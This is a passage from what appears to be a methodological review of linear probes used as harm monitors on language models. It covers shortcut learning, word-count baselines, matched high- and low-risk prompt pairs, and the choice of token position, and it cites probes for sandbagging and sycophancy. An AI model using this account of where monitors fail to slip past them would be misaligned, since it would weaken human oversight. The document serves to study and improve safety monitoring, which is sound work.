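|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

The largest Gemma model, trained on ForbiddenQuestions, classified none of the HarmBench prompts correctly. Each unseen collection contains only one class, so its accuracy is the share of prompts on the correct side of a fixed threshold. If every score in a new collection drops by the same amount, accuracy can fall to zero even though harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. Accuracy on a single class can't rule this out, and AUROC can't be calculated without both classes.

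Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, shows that thresholds do move in this way. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that a well-calibrated model should refuse. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a second benchmark, but the AUROC on OR-Bench was still 0.67 to 0.84. Part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues report may therefore come from a shifted threshold, though the drop in AUROC from XSTest to OR-Bench shows that the probes also ranked prompts less accurately.

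Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier on the text alone. Such a classifier counts how often each word $w$ occurs in the prompt and adds up

$$\sum_w n_w \log \frac{p(w \mid \text{malicious})}{p(w \mid \text{benign})}$$

A word that is 20 times as common in malicious prompts adds about 3 to the score each time it occurs, and a word equally common in both classes adds nothing. Word order doesn't affect the score unless the researcher also counts pairs or triples of words. Within the training collections, these classifiers' accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

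Two classifiers can both be nearly perfect for different reasons, so the probes weren't necessarily counting words. But these collections can't be used to distinguish a word counter from a detector of harm, so a score of 99% on them is no evidence that a probe detects harm. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already reached 94% to 98% within the training collections, which suggests that the probes did rely on words.

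### Harmless content in the same sentence

To separate content from phrasing, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The existing probes' accuracy fell from about 99% to between 8% and 37% on these "cleaned" prompts.

The cleaned prompts are harmless, so the correct answer is "benign". An accuracy of 8% therefore means that the probe raised a false alarm on 92% of them, including prompts about bread.

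Next, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts so that they kept their harmless meaning but lost their original phrasing. Accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The rates at which one probe (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca) called the prompts malicious make the pattern clearer:

| Content | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nearly all | Not tested |
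| Harmless | 79% | 4% |

The left-hand column shows that content made some difference, but much less than it should have. The bottom row shows a large effect of phrasing. The empty cell leaves open how the probe would respond to harmful requests in the new phrasing. If it also failed to flag them, it would be responding almost exclusively to form, whereas flagging them would mean it combines form and content.

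Two further problems with the data call for caution. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some cleaned prompts must have been odd English, and some may have kept fragments of the harmful words, either of which could raise the number of false alarms. The training data also never contained a harmless prompt in AdvBench's phrasing, so training did not discourage the probe from using phrasing as evidence. The experiment therefore shows what a probe learns from badly matched data and does not establish what the activations contain.

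Wang and colleagues accept that the models may recognise harm. When asked directly, three chat models classified prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench with 96.5% to 100% accuracy. But classifying by word counts also works well on these collections, so they are a poor test of whether a model understands harm. The cleaned prompts would have been a better test.

### Trigger words

Single words can mislead a probe even when the phrasing is ordinary. XSTest contains safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

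Training probes on safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words helps. Tsatsos did this with XSTest, which pairs nearly every type of safe prompt with an unsafe counterpart, and tested each probe on types of prompt it had not seen. The best classifier using only the text had an AUROC of 0.73, and one using only the number of characters had 0.51, close to guessing. Probes on four pretrained models reached 0.88 to 0.93. Since both classes shared the alarming words, the probes must have picked up something beyond individual words.

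The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts also sound dangerous but come from different authors. The text classifier scored 0.64 there, compared with 0.67 for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 for the best of the four. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, and 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. A researcher who had used only Alpaca as the low-risk set would have reported almost no false alarms. (OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so a few of these "harmless" prompts may not be.)

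### When AUROC falls below 0.5

*The Illusion of Intent*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, describes linear probes as sophisticated keyword counters. Removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of its probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models.

Probe scores with an AUROC below 0.10 still carry information about the class, because uninformative scores would give an AUROC close to 0.5. At 0.10, the ranking is mostly reversed, and changing the sign of every score would give an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, d′ is about −1.8, which means the class means are 1.8 standard deviations apart in the wrong order.

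The editing itself could produce such a reversal. Suppose malicious prompts score 5 on average because of their trigger words, while benign prompts score 1 because they occasionally mention attacks or poisons too. If the researcher deletes every trigger word from the malicious prompts only, their average might fall to 0, below the benign average. It is unclear whether this happened in the study, but editing both classes by the same rule would avoid the problem.

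The reversed ranking still counts against the claim that the probe detects intent. Flipping the probe's sign would not fix the monitor, because it would then fail on prompts that do contain the words. To check whether any usable information remains, the researcher can train a new probe on edited prompts and test it on other edited prompts. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that the words were the only difference a linear probe could use. A high AUROC would show that the classes still differ in some way, though not necessarily in intent.

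*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for deliberate underperformance, excessive agreement with the user, and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, had a milder effect here, lowering AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

### Recognising the dataset

A probe can combine many small clues to recognise which collection a prompt came from, even if no single word or phrase identifies the collection. Fomin measured the extent of this effect using about 105,000 samples from 18 datasets. The malicious samples include harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract secret information. Six of the datasets contain only malicious samples and five contain only benign ones, so a probe that recognises any of these eleven sources can label its samples correctly.

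The source was easy to identify. A classifier using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified the correct dataset 89% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, each meant to represent a single concept.

Fomin then compared two ways of testing a probe for malicious prompts. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, gave an AUROC of 0.996. Training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, for each dataset in turn, gave 0.912. Across four models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 points. It was still 12.5 points among five datasets that contain both classes, so it doesn't come only from datasets with a single label.

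To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight $w_j$ in the full classifier with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ was missing:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.2 when the researcher leaves out a collection of emails, $r_j$ is at most 0.1, and the feature was probably useful mainly for recognising emails. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts.

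The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the directions that identify datasets, reweighting the samples and balancing the classes all failed to close it. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, say that the earlier work found no causal role for the shortcut features it had identified. Another explanation is that an unseen dataset often contains an unseen kind of attack. A probe trained on direct requests for harmful information may do badly on instructions hidden in tool outputs even if it uses no shortcut. The drop on a held-out source therefore reflects both the difficulty of the new material and reliance on the source, and a researcher shouldn't attribute all of it to the latter.

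David and Fomin also show that changing every prompt's format in the same way can improve results on unseen sources. They appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the input and read the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised AUROC by up to four points on average. The instruction worked about as well when the classes were called "A" and "B" as when they were called "malicious" and "benign". An irrelevant sentence about the ocean made almost no difference on Llama and Qwen models. They do not claim that the improved probe detects harm itself.

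### Technical vocabulary

High-risk and low-risk prompts share the most vocabulary where experts do legitimate work on dangerous subjects. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that monitor conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, where the high-risk class is harmful or policy-violating exchanges. Existing probes often raised false alarms when a harmless conversation contained sensitive biological terms, even though their training data included plenty of harmless technical text.

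He and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the way these probes combine scores. Many give most of the weight to the few highest-scoring tokens, so one technical term can decide the result. They propose averaging the scores within windows of 16 tokens and then taking the mean of the eight highest windows. If a harmless question has one window with a score of 6 and the rest at 0, its maximum is 6 but its mean over eight windows is 0.75. A harmful conversation with eight windows at 3 has a lower maximum but a higher mean, so the new rule correctly ranks it above the harmless question. The method also penalises uneven scores in harmless training conversations.

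Together, these changes closed 31% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC, which raises a baseline of 0.974 to about 0.982. They also increased the share of harmful cases caught at a 1% false positive rate by about 36% relative to the baselines. Combining scores better can therefore reduce the problem, but the researcher still can't tell from the combined score why any one window scored highly.

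The same difficulty will arise in the running example, because pharmacists, toxicologists and forensic doctors all ask about lethal doses. If the low-risk prompts don't include such questions, the data gives the probe little basis for distinguishing dangerous requests from professional ones. Cybersecurity has a similar problem, since requests to attack a system closely resemble requests to defend one.

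### Short and long prompts

If the high-risk prompts are longer, length alone can separate the classes. A probe can also fail on prompts longer than those it was trained on. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained to detect cyber-offensive requests in short prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generalised poorly to long prompts.

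Averaging scores over tokens can make a short harmful passage hard to detect in a long document. Suppose that the tokens of a harmful 50-token passage score 4 and all other tokens score 0. The passage averages 4 on its own, but a 5,000-token document containing it averages only 0.04. Taking the highest score prevents this, but longer texts have more chances to produce a high score by accident. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

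Their solution, MultiMax, learns several scoring vectors, takes the highest token score for each and adds these scores up. It did better on long prompts than existing designs. Training directly on long prompts could achieve similar results, but cost over ten times as much. The researchers still needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns.

For a comparison of 200 prompts, a simpler remedy is to match prompt lengths across the two classes and report the AUROC for predicting class from length alone. If the conclusions are meant to apply to full medical records, some test prompts should be as long as those records.

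### Three checks

The researcher should train text-only classifiers on the same splits as the probe, ideally with more than one kind of text feature, and report their results beside the probe's. On XSTest, Tsatsos got an AUROC of 0.68 with single words and 0.73 with sequences of three to five characters, so comparing the probe only with the single-word classifier would have overstated the probe's advantage.

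*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) gives a baseline of this kind for fine-tuned models. Word counts separated its harmful and benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, while probes on the original chat models reached about 0.96 to 0.97. When the researchers applied the probes unchanged to versions whose safety behaviour they had damaged by fine-tuning, the probes' AUROC exceeded the word-count baseline in 67 of 72 comparisons. However, the models separated the same prompts almost as well before any safety training, so the margin over word counts is not evidence of safety training.

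A probe could also outperform a word-count classifier because the language model has information about vocabulary that the classifier lacks. A word-count classifier trained on 200 prompts has no weight for "arsenic" if the word never occurred in them. A language model may give "arsenic" and "cyanide" similar starting vectors, so a probe that was trained on only one of the words could recognise the other. A stricter baseline would be a probe trained on the average of the starting vectors of all the tokens in each prompt. This average contains the model's information about individual words but nothing about their order or context.

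**An untrained network.** A network with random weights still gives different words different vectors, and its layers mix these without having learned anything about language. Probing such a network shows how well a probe can do the task when the network is untrained. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights, on which an ideal probe should have low accuracy.

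How well probes on untrained networks perform depends on the task. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) cites an earlier result in which such probes classified the sentiment of sentences with up to 80.7% accuracy. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), by contrast, probes on an untrained model did significantly worse than probes on the trained one, averaged over 247 grammatical tasks. Sentiment depends heavily on a few telling words, and in many collections of harmful prompts, such words also largely distinguish the harmful prompts from harmless ones.

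The evidence is weaker for harmful prompts themselves. It comes from exploratory forum work, not peer reviewed, on training checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 7B. The difference in means between harmful prompts and Alpaca instructions had an AUROC of about 0.9 when the network had barely begun training. After a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUROC fell to about 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories of harm but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. An untrained network can't recognise a threat to privacy, so the rewritten prompts must still have differed in something simpler, perhaps sentence structure. The exact numbers need replication, but they are a good reason to run this check before attributing a high AUROC to anything the model has learned.

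The researcher should keep at least one source out of both training and the choice of layer. Ideally, this source contains both classes, so that AUROC can be computed. If it contains only harmful prompts, the researcher can follow David and Fomin, who ranked the malicious prompts of each held-out dataset against one fixed pool of benign prompts. The pool needs to include some harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because everyday instructions alone would make the test too easy. Reporting both the AUROC and the share of prompts above the old threshold would show whether the ranking failed or only the threshold needs adjusting.

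In the running example, the 100 high-risk prompts could come from four sources, with low-risk medical questions from the same four. Training a probe on three sources and testing it on the fourth, with each source held out in turn, would use all 200 prompts. Each test would have only 25 prompts per class, so an AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92. That is too wide to compare sources, but narrow enough to show whether a within-source AUROC of 0.99 depended mostly on features specific to the source. A probe could still score well by using a difference in topic or phrasing that all four sources share. Removing that difference requires pairs of prompts that differ only in risk.

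## Matched prompts that differ only in risk

A matched pair is a high-risk prompt and a low-risk prompt with similar topic, wording and form. Matching makes the two classes harder to tell apart by vocabulary, length or source, so any remaining difference in activations is easier to attribute to risk. The match is always approximate, because identical prompts would produce identical activations.

### Building and checking pairs

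The simplest method is to take one request and change the smallest part that determines whether it is risky. In the running example, a low-risk prompt might be "My mother has approved this. Write a polite message asking the pharmacy to send her painkillers to my address." The high-risk version replaces the first sentence with "My mother mustn't discover this." A keyword filter would flag neither prompt, but the user in the second is probably trying to take their mother's painkillers.

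Both versions have 19 words, and everything after the first sentence is identical. If the researcher reads the activation at the last token, any difference between the two versions must come from the first sentence through attention. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) uses this design outside safety, to study whether someone showing off a homemade birdhouse wants praise or criticism.

Word overlap and length are two quick checks of how closely a pair of prompts matches. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both prompts divided by the number that appear in either, which gives 15/19, or 0.79, for the pharmacy pair. Length should be counted in the model's tokens, since a tokenizer may split "mustn't" into several pieces. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) applied both checks to recorded runs of AI agents. Each of its 258 pairs had one run with harmful content and one without,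 both from the same scenario. The median word overlap was 0.59 and the median length ratio was 1.01.

Matching length alone controls for much less. *Skin-Deep* (2026) matched 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts by token count, but took the harmful ones from AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails and the benign ones from Alpaca and another collection of ordinary instructions. Topic, phrasing and source could still separate the two classes.

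Another useful check is whether editing alone affects the activations. For unsafe tool use, *Agent Safety From Within* compared each safe run with an unsafe version and with a placebo edit. In Qwen3-4B, the unsafe version scored higher than the safe one in 98.1% of pairs, but the placebo scored higher than the safe one in only 54.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance. An edit alone therefore had little effect on the score.

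Automatic checks can't show that the prompts in a pair differ in risk, so someone has to read them. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports the largest matched-pair test of activation probes discussed here. Schwarz had language models draft pairs of prompts that shared a topic and were framed similarly but requested different actions, then reviewed every pair by hand for directness, structure, missing context and duplication. A prompt counted as harmful only if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm. Dangerous vocabulary wasn't enough, so a request to analyse or moderate harmful material could be the harmless half of a pair.

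### Keeping pairs together

Both members of a pair need to be on the same side of a train-test split. They have opposite labels, so separating them can make a probe look worse than it is, whereas separating paraphrases, which share a label, makes it look better.

Suppose the activations contain information about topic but none about risk. If the high-risk pharmacy prompt is in the training set, the probe may learn to give pharmacy messages high scores, and it will then wrongly give a high score to the low-risk pharmacy prompt in the test set. If every pair is split this way, the AUROC can fall far below 0.5, and the researcher might conclude that the model represents risk backwards. If both prompts in each pair stay in the same set, a probe that has learned only topics gives them similar scores, so the pairs don't raise its AUROC.

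The bootstrap should likewise resample whole pairs, as Schwarz did. To test against chance, the researcher can swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs instead of shuffling them across the whole dataset. Swapping within pairs keeps the topics balanced between the classes in every run.

### Averaging the differences within pairs

For $n$ pairs, the average of the within-pair differences is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^H - x_i^L\right) = \mu_H - \mu_L$$

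This is the ordinary difference in means, so the formula itself offers no protection from confounding. The protection comes from the choice of prompts. If pair $i$ has a topic that shifts both activations by $t_i$, then

$$x_i^H - x_i^L = (c + t_i + r + e_i^H) - (c + t_i + e_i^L) = r + e_i^H - e_i^L$$

where $c$ is the part common to all prompts, $r$ is the effect of risk and the $e$ terms are noise. The topic cancels even if pharmacy messages and travel questions have very different activations. Anything that changes whenever risk changes does not cancel. If every high-risk prompt mentions secrecy, for example, the effect of secrecy remains in $\bar d$.

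Pairing also reduces noise. In the earlier worst case, noise alone gave a difference in means of length 9 with 100 prompts per class. If the members of each pair have a correlation of 0.9 in every dimension, the length falls to

$$\sqrt{4096 \times \tfrac{2(1-0.9)}{100}} \approx 2.9$$

A researcher would need about 1,000 unmatched prompts per class to get the same precision. The gain from matching depends on how similar the activations are within each pair, which the researcher can measure.

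Pairs also allow a second measure of success, the share of pairs in which the high-risk prompt scores higher. This share can be much higher than the AUROC. Suppose three pairs have scores of 3 and 2, 6 and 5, and 9 and 8, with the high-risk score first. The ranking within every pair is correct, but when each high-risk score is compared with each low-risk score, only six of the nine comparisons are correct, for an AUROC of 0.67. A monitor scores one request at a time, without a matched prompt for comparison, so the perfect ranking within pairs would be of little use.

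### What happens to a probe trained on broad data

Schwarz tested probes on 450 pairs in four groups. The main group, Twin-70, has 70 pairs, which a reviewer initially judged without knowing which prompt in each pair was meant to be harmful. The models were two versions of Mistral, two of Qwen 2.5 and one of Llama 3.1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The Llama model and the smaller Qwen model were community versions whose publishers had altered their refusal behaviour, so they are poor evidence about ordinary refusal. However, the pattern below also appeared in the unmodified models.

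For each model, Schwarz computed the difference in mean activations between 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. Schwarz used a separate set of the same size to choose the layer and a threshold meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests, then kept the direction, layer and threshold fixed. The AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on the broad test, which compared new AdvBench requests with the safe questions from XSTest, and 0.701 to 0.860 on Twin-70.

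Because of this drop, the probes blocked 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless requests in Twin-70 at the fixed threshold, while still catching 94.3% to 100% of the harmful ones. The Llama probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. At the same thresholds, the probes had blocked at most 1.2% of the XSTest questions, so testing on that benchmark had not revealed the problem, even though it is designed to provoke false alarms.

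A badly placed threshold explains only part of the problem. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on others, the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 22.9% to 32.9%. Within pairs, the harmful request scored higher 82.9% to 92.9% of the time, so the probes responded to something related to risk, but differences between topics were large enough to hide it.

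Schwarz calls this combination of strong results on broad data and persistent errors on matched pairs the "Entanglement Wall". Three of the five probes met all the criteria set in advance. The other two, both Qwen probes, had mixed results because their confidence intervals extended below the required margins. On the other three groups of pairs, every model's AUROC again fell, by 0.165 to 0.344.

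Replacing the difference in means with a trained classifier changed the type of error. Logistic probes and two kinds of nonlinear classifier, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, blocked at most 21.4% of the harmless requests but caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful ones. The logistic probes ranked the requests somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.799 to 0.893.

The models' activations do differ between harmful requests and legitimate work on the same topic, although the first probes failed to separate the two. Classifiers trained on the matched labels of some Twin-70 pairs and tested on the rest had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the three models tried. The same classifiers scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other groups without retraining. The first probes thus failed because of what their training data had taught them to use.

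The successful classifiers also used activations from a different token and layer, and their prompts had a chat template, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement. Even so, the distinction must be readable somewhere in the activations.

### New shortcuts in matched data

The probe may have learned a new shortcut from the matched labels. People and language models that write pairs may give every harmless request a reassuring phrase about authorisation, or use different verbs in the two halves. A probe trained on some of the pairs can use these patterns to classify the others.

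Schwarz's text-only controls support the objection. A classifier using words and two-word phrases, trained on the same matched labels, had an AUROC of 0.955 on Twin-70. Adding activation readouts to text-only predictions brought no measurable improvement. The results for different training data show how much the wording still reveals:

| Training data | Activations, AUROC on Twin-70 | Words and two-word phrases, AUROC on Twin-70 |
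|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.701–0.860 | 0.535 |
| Separate reference collection | 0.943–0.974 | — |
| Other Twin-70 pairs | 0.980–0.995 | 0.955 |

The harmful and harmless requests have to differ somewhere in their text, so a good text-only result doesn't prove there is a shortcut. For example, the word "unauthorised" may be what makes a request harmful. But as with the unmatched collections, a high AUROC alone can't show that the probe uses more than recurring words.

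The middle row is better evidence against the objection. Two of Schwarz's methods used a separate reference collection of about 3,000 requests in 43 categories to estimate how harmful and harmless activations differ, and corrected for the covariance between dimensions. They did not use Twin-70 labels to fit their scores, so they couldn't have learned patterns peculiar to those pairs. However, the same person reviewed both collections, and language models wrote part of the reference collection too, so the two may share some patterns. A word-based classifier trained on the reference collection would help show how much these shared patterns matter.

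With thresholds set on reference data, these methods still blocked 12.9% to 25.7% of the harmless Twin-70 requests. They blocked fewer harmless requests in the other groups, but in the worst case caught only 56.2% of the harmful ones.

When prompts are matched on one feature, a probe can still use another as a shortcut. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) paired harmful and harmless requests with identical photographs, so a probe using only the image could do no better than guess. But a text-only probe, with a grey rectangle in place of the photograph, had an AUROC of 0.965 on one model and 0.936 on the other. On the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 hazard-related words, its AUROC was 0.976 and 0.973, because the harmful and harmless requests also differed in their framing and in the things they mentioned.

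The pharmacy pair has the same weakness. If all 100 high-risk prompts began with "My mother mustn't discover this", a probe could get a perfect score by detecting that sentence. The researcher should make requests risky in several ways, such as secrecy, a missing prescription or an intention to hurt someone, and vary the wording of each. *They Infer What You Meant* wrote eight phrasings of each intent and tested the probe on a phrasing left out of training. Leaving out one kind of risk entirely would be a harder and more informative test, and testing on pairs written by a different author would be better still.

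### Varying risk and wording independently

When a wording feature tends to accompany risk, the researcher can deliberately vary both. A factorial design includes every combination. Suppose that high-risk prompts are usually more specific than low-risk ones, and that the average scores along some direction are as follows:

| | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 5 | 9 |
| Low-risk | 2 | 6 |

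Risk raises the score by 3 for both vague and specific prompts, and specificity raises it by 4 at both levels of risk. A researcher who had only specific high-risk prompts and vague low-risk ones would find a difference of 7 and might attribute all of it to risk. If specific high-risk prompts scored 12 instead of 9, risk would add 3 to vague prompts and 6 to specific ones. With this interaction, any single figure for the effect of risk would be misleading.

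RiskCueBench, a benchmark by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, has this structure but crosses two wording features. Each of 120 high-risk intents appears in four versions, with or without specific context and with or without an explicit cue that the subject is risky. The action, object and goal stay the same. If $y$ is the average result, with the first subscript for specificity and the second for the cue, the three contrasts are

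$$\text{specificity} = y_{10} - y_{00}, \qquad \text{cue} = y_{01} - y_{00}, \qquad \text{interaction} = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

The study measured replies rather than activations, in 25 groups of models. It compared a pair of prompts only if the model could restate the intent of both, to exclude cases where the model had misunderstood the request. Adding specific context lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 6.8 to 30.8. The explicit cue had a smaller effect, and its interval included zero. When the researchers required a perfect restatement, the effect of specific context shrank and was no longer statistically clear.

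The refusal rates are hard to interpret because the prompts are deliberately abstract. Some published examples ask the model to judge whether a request is risky, and a careful assistant could reasonably answer that. The design is still useful for studying activations if the researcher adds low-risk versions of each request, because the benchmark's harmless controls match its risk categories but not its individual requests. In the running example, the 200 prompts would consist of 50 basic requests, each written in the four combinations of risk and specificity. All four versions of a request would have to stay on the same side of the split. The researcher could also fit a direction on vague prompts and test it on specific ones.

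Explicitness is another important feature to vary. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that a model's internal harm reading also rises when a request with the same intent is worded more explicitly.

Writing prompts for all four combinations of two features doesn't guarantee that the features vary independently. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) began with secret instructions that were either harmless and consistent with the model's assigned role, or harmful and inconsistent with it. Either difference could have explained the results, so the researchers added the two missing combinations. But the harmful instructions that fitted the role scored only 22.7 on measured harm, against 72.1 for those that didn't. Comparing these two groups would therefore mix the effect of fit with the effect of a large difference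 in harm. Rating every combination on both features before recording any activations would reveal such a problem.

### Limits of matching

Good pairs take a lot of work to write, so datasets of them are usually small. Twin-70 has seven pairs in each of its ten categories, so one wrong decision changes a category's false-block rate by 14 percentage points. Even over all 70 pairs, the best AUROC of 0.860 has a 95% interval of 0.806 to 0.912. Pairs written for a study also can't show how often a monitor would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic.

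The labels are also open to dispute because no second person reviewed them. Schwarz did have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol label the 900 requests without seeing the original labels, and its labels matched the originals for 94.2% of requests. Leaving out the pairs with contradictory labels changed the AUROC by at most 0.023 in any test, so label errors of this kind are unlikely to explain the main result. The matching was less reliable. The model classified the two requests as having the same frame in only 72.1% of pairs when it was shown both together.

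Labelling the model's replies can be harder than labelling the prompts. In a human check of 400 RiskCueBench records, chosen to over-represent borderline cases, the final labels matched the human consensus 77.3% of the time on refusal but only 40.4% of the time on a five-point safety score. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording an automatic judge's prompt without changing its meaning could shift the measured rate of harmful replies by more than 20 percentage points.

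Some risk depends on facts that the prompt doesn't contain. A nurse and a poisoner could send the same question about lethal doses. The activations would be identical, so no probe could separate the two cases, however well the researcher had matched the training data. Schwarz therefore labelled the request as written, without accounting for the sender's real intention or authority.

Finally, matching by topic removes any difference in risk that comes from the topic itself. A question about a child's paracetamol dose is high-stakes mainly because an overdose could injure the child. Replacing the medicine with sunscreen would lower the stakes but change the topic, while a version on the same topic might keep most of the risk. A model could treat all questions about children's medicine doses as dangerous and show no difference within matched pairs. To detect this, the researcher needs a separate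 comparison between topics, with the controls for wording and source described earlier.

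## Which token to read: recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Even with well-matched prompts, the researcher has to choose which token's activation to compare. The same prompts, model and layer can give two nearly perpendicular directions, one from the last token of the request and one from the last token of the chat template, a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues propose that this is because the first mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse it.

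### What each token can contain

In "How do I kill the lights in my room?", the activation at "kill" can reflect only the first four words, which could also continue with "my uncle", but by the question mark it can reflect the whole question. The template tokens follow, which in Llama 3 are a marker that ends the user's turn, a header that names the assistant, and a line break. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the activation at the line break, so if the reply will start with "I'm sorry", the final layer's activation there must contain that information.

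An average over all tokens mixes these stages because it includes activations from before the decisive word. Averaging can still be a good choice for monitoring long conversations, as McKenzie and colleagues found, but it makes differences between high-risk and low-risk prompts harder to interpret. A direction fitted at one token may also fail at others. When Sadeghi and Becker applied a last-token direction to every token and kept the highest score, the AUROC fell. They caution that a direction fitted to all tokens might have done better, because other tokens have their own class averages and spread.

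The activations also vary in fewer dimensions near the reply. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the effective number of dimensions, $k$ in the earlier noise formula, in four open-weight models. It was 9 to 15 at a template token just before the reply, and above 33 at tokens of ordinary text in the three models with a reported value. With 100 prompts per class, noise alone would give a d′ of about 0.5 on the fitting prompts if $k$ were 15, and 0.9 if it were 40. Cosines between directions also need a higher baseline at the template token. The 95th percentile for random directions there was 0.41 to 0.51, compared with the 0.03 expected in 4,096 dimensions of equal variance.

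### The identity of the last token

Part of the difference in means at the last token of the request may come from how the prompts end, for example whether that token is a word or a full stop.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found an extreme case. They gave the same safety training to one-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs. For each run they took the difference in means between harmful requests and Alpaca instructions at the last token of the request, and scored other prompts along it. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the final token explained:

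$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar s_g - \bar s)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}$$

Here $g$ runs over the groups of prompts that share a final token, $n_g$ is the size of a group and $\bar s_g$ its average score. In 71 of the 75 runs, $\eta^2$ was 0.97 to 0.99, so prompts with the same final token got almost the same score whatever they asked for. In the other four runs $\eta^2$ was 0.03 to 0.05, so the large number of groups can't explain the high values.

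The likely cause is that 84% of the harmful requests ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Under the earlier model of wording, the difference in means would then include 65% of the "ends in a word" vector. Scores from different pretraining runs correlated at 0.99, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for a strong replication. The correlation fell to 0.74 after Chang and colleagues subtracted the average score for each final token, so the scores also reflected something else that the runs shared.

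Final tokens distort the direction when they differ between classes. This would explain an apparently conflicting result in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), where replacing the final colon of a prompt with a full stop hardly changed the direction between true and false statements, especially in later layers. In each version, all the statements ended in the same token, so its effect would largely cancel when one class average is subtracted from the other.

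The researcher should therefore end all 200 prompts with the same punctuation, and preferably the same words, as in the pharmacy pair. If that is impossible, centring the scores within each group of prompts that share a final token is a useful check. Reading activations at the template tokens instead reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In one of the later layers of Chang and colleagues' models, the final token of the request still explained 19% to 57% of the variance in scores at the last template token.

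### When the model refuses every high-risk prompt

A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. If $H$ is 1 for a high-risk prompt and $F$ is 1 for a prompt that the model refuses, with $h$ and $f$ the shifts that go with them, the activation is

$$x = c + H\,h + F\,f + \text{noise}$$

When the model refuses every high-risk prompt and no low-risk prompt, the difference in means is $h + f$, and no amount of data from these two classes can separate $h$ from $f$.

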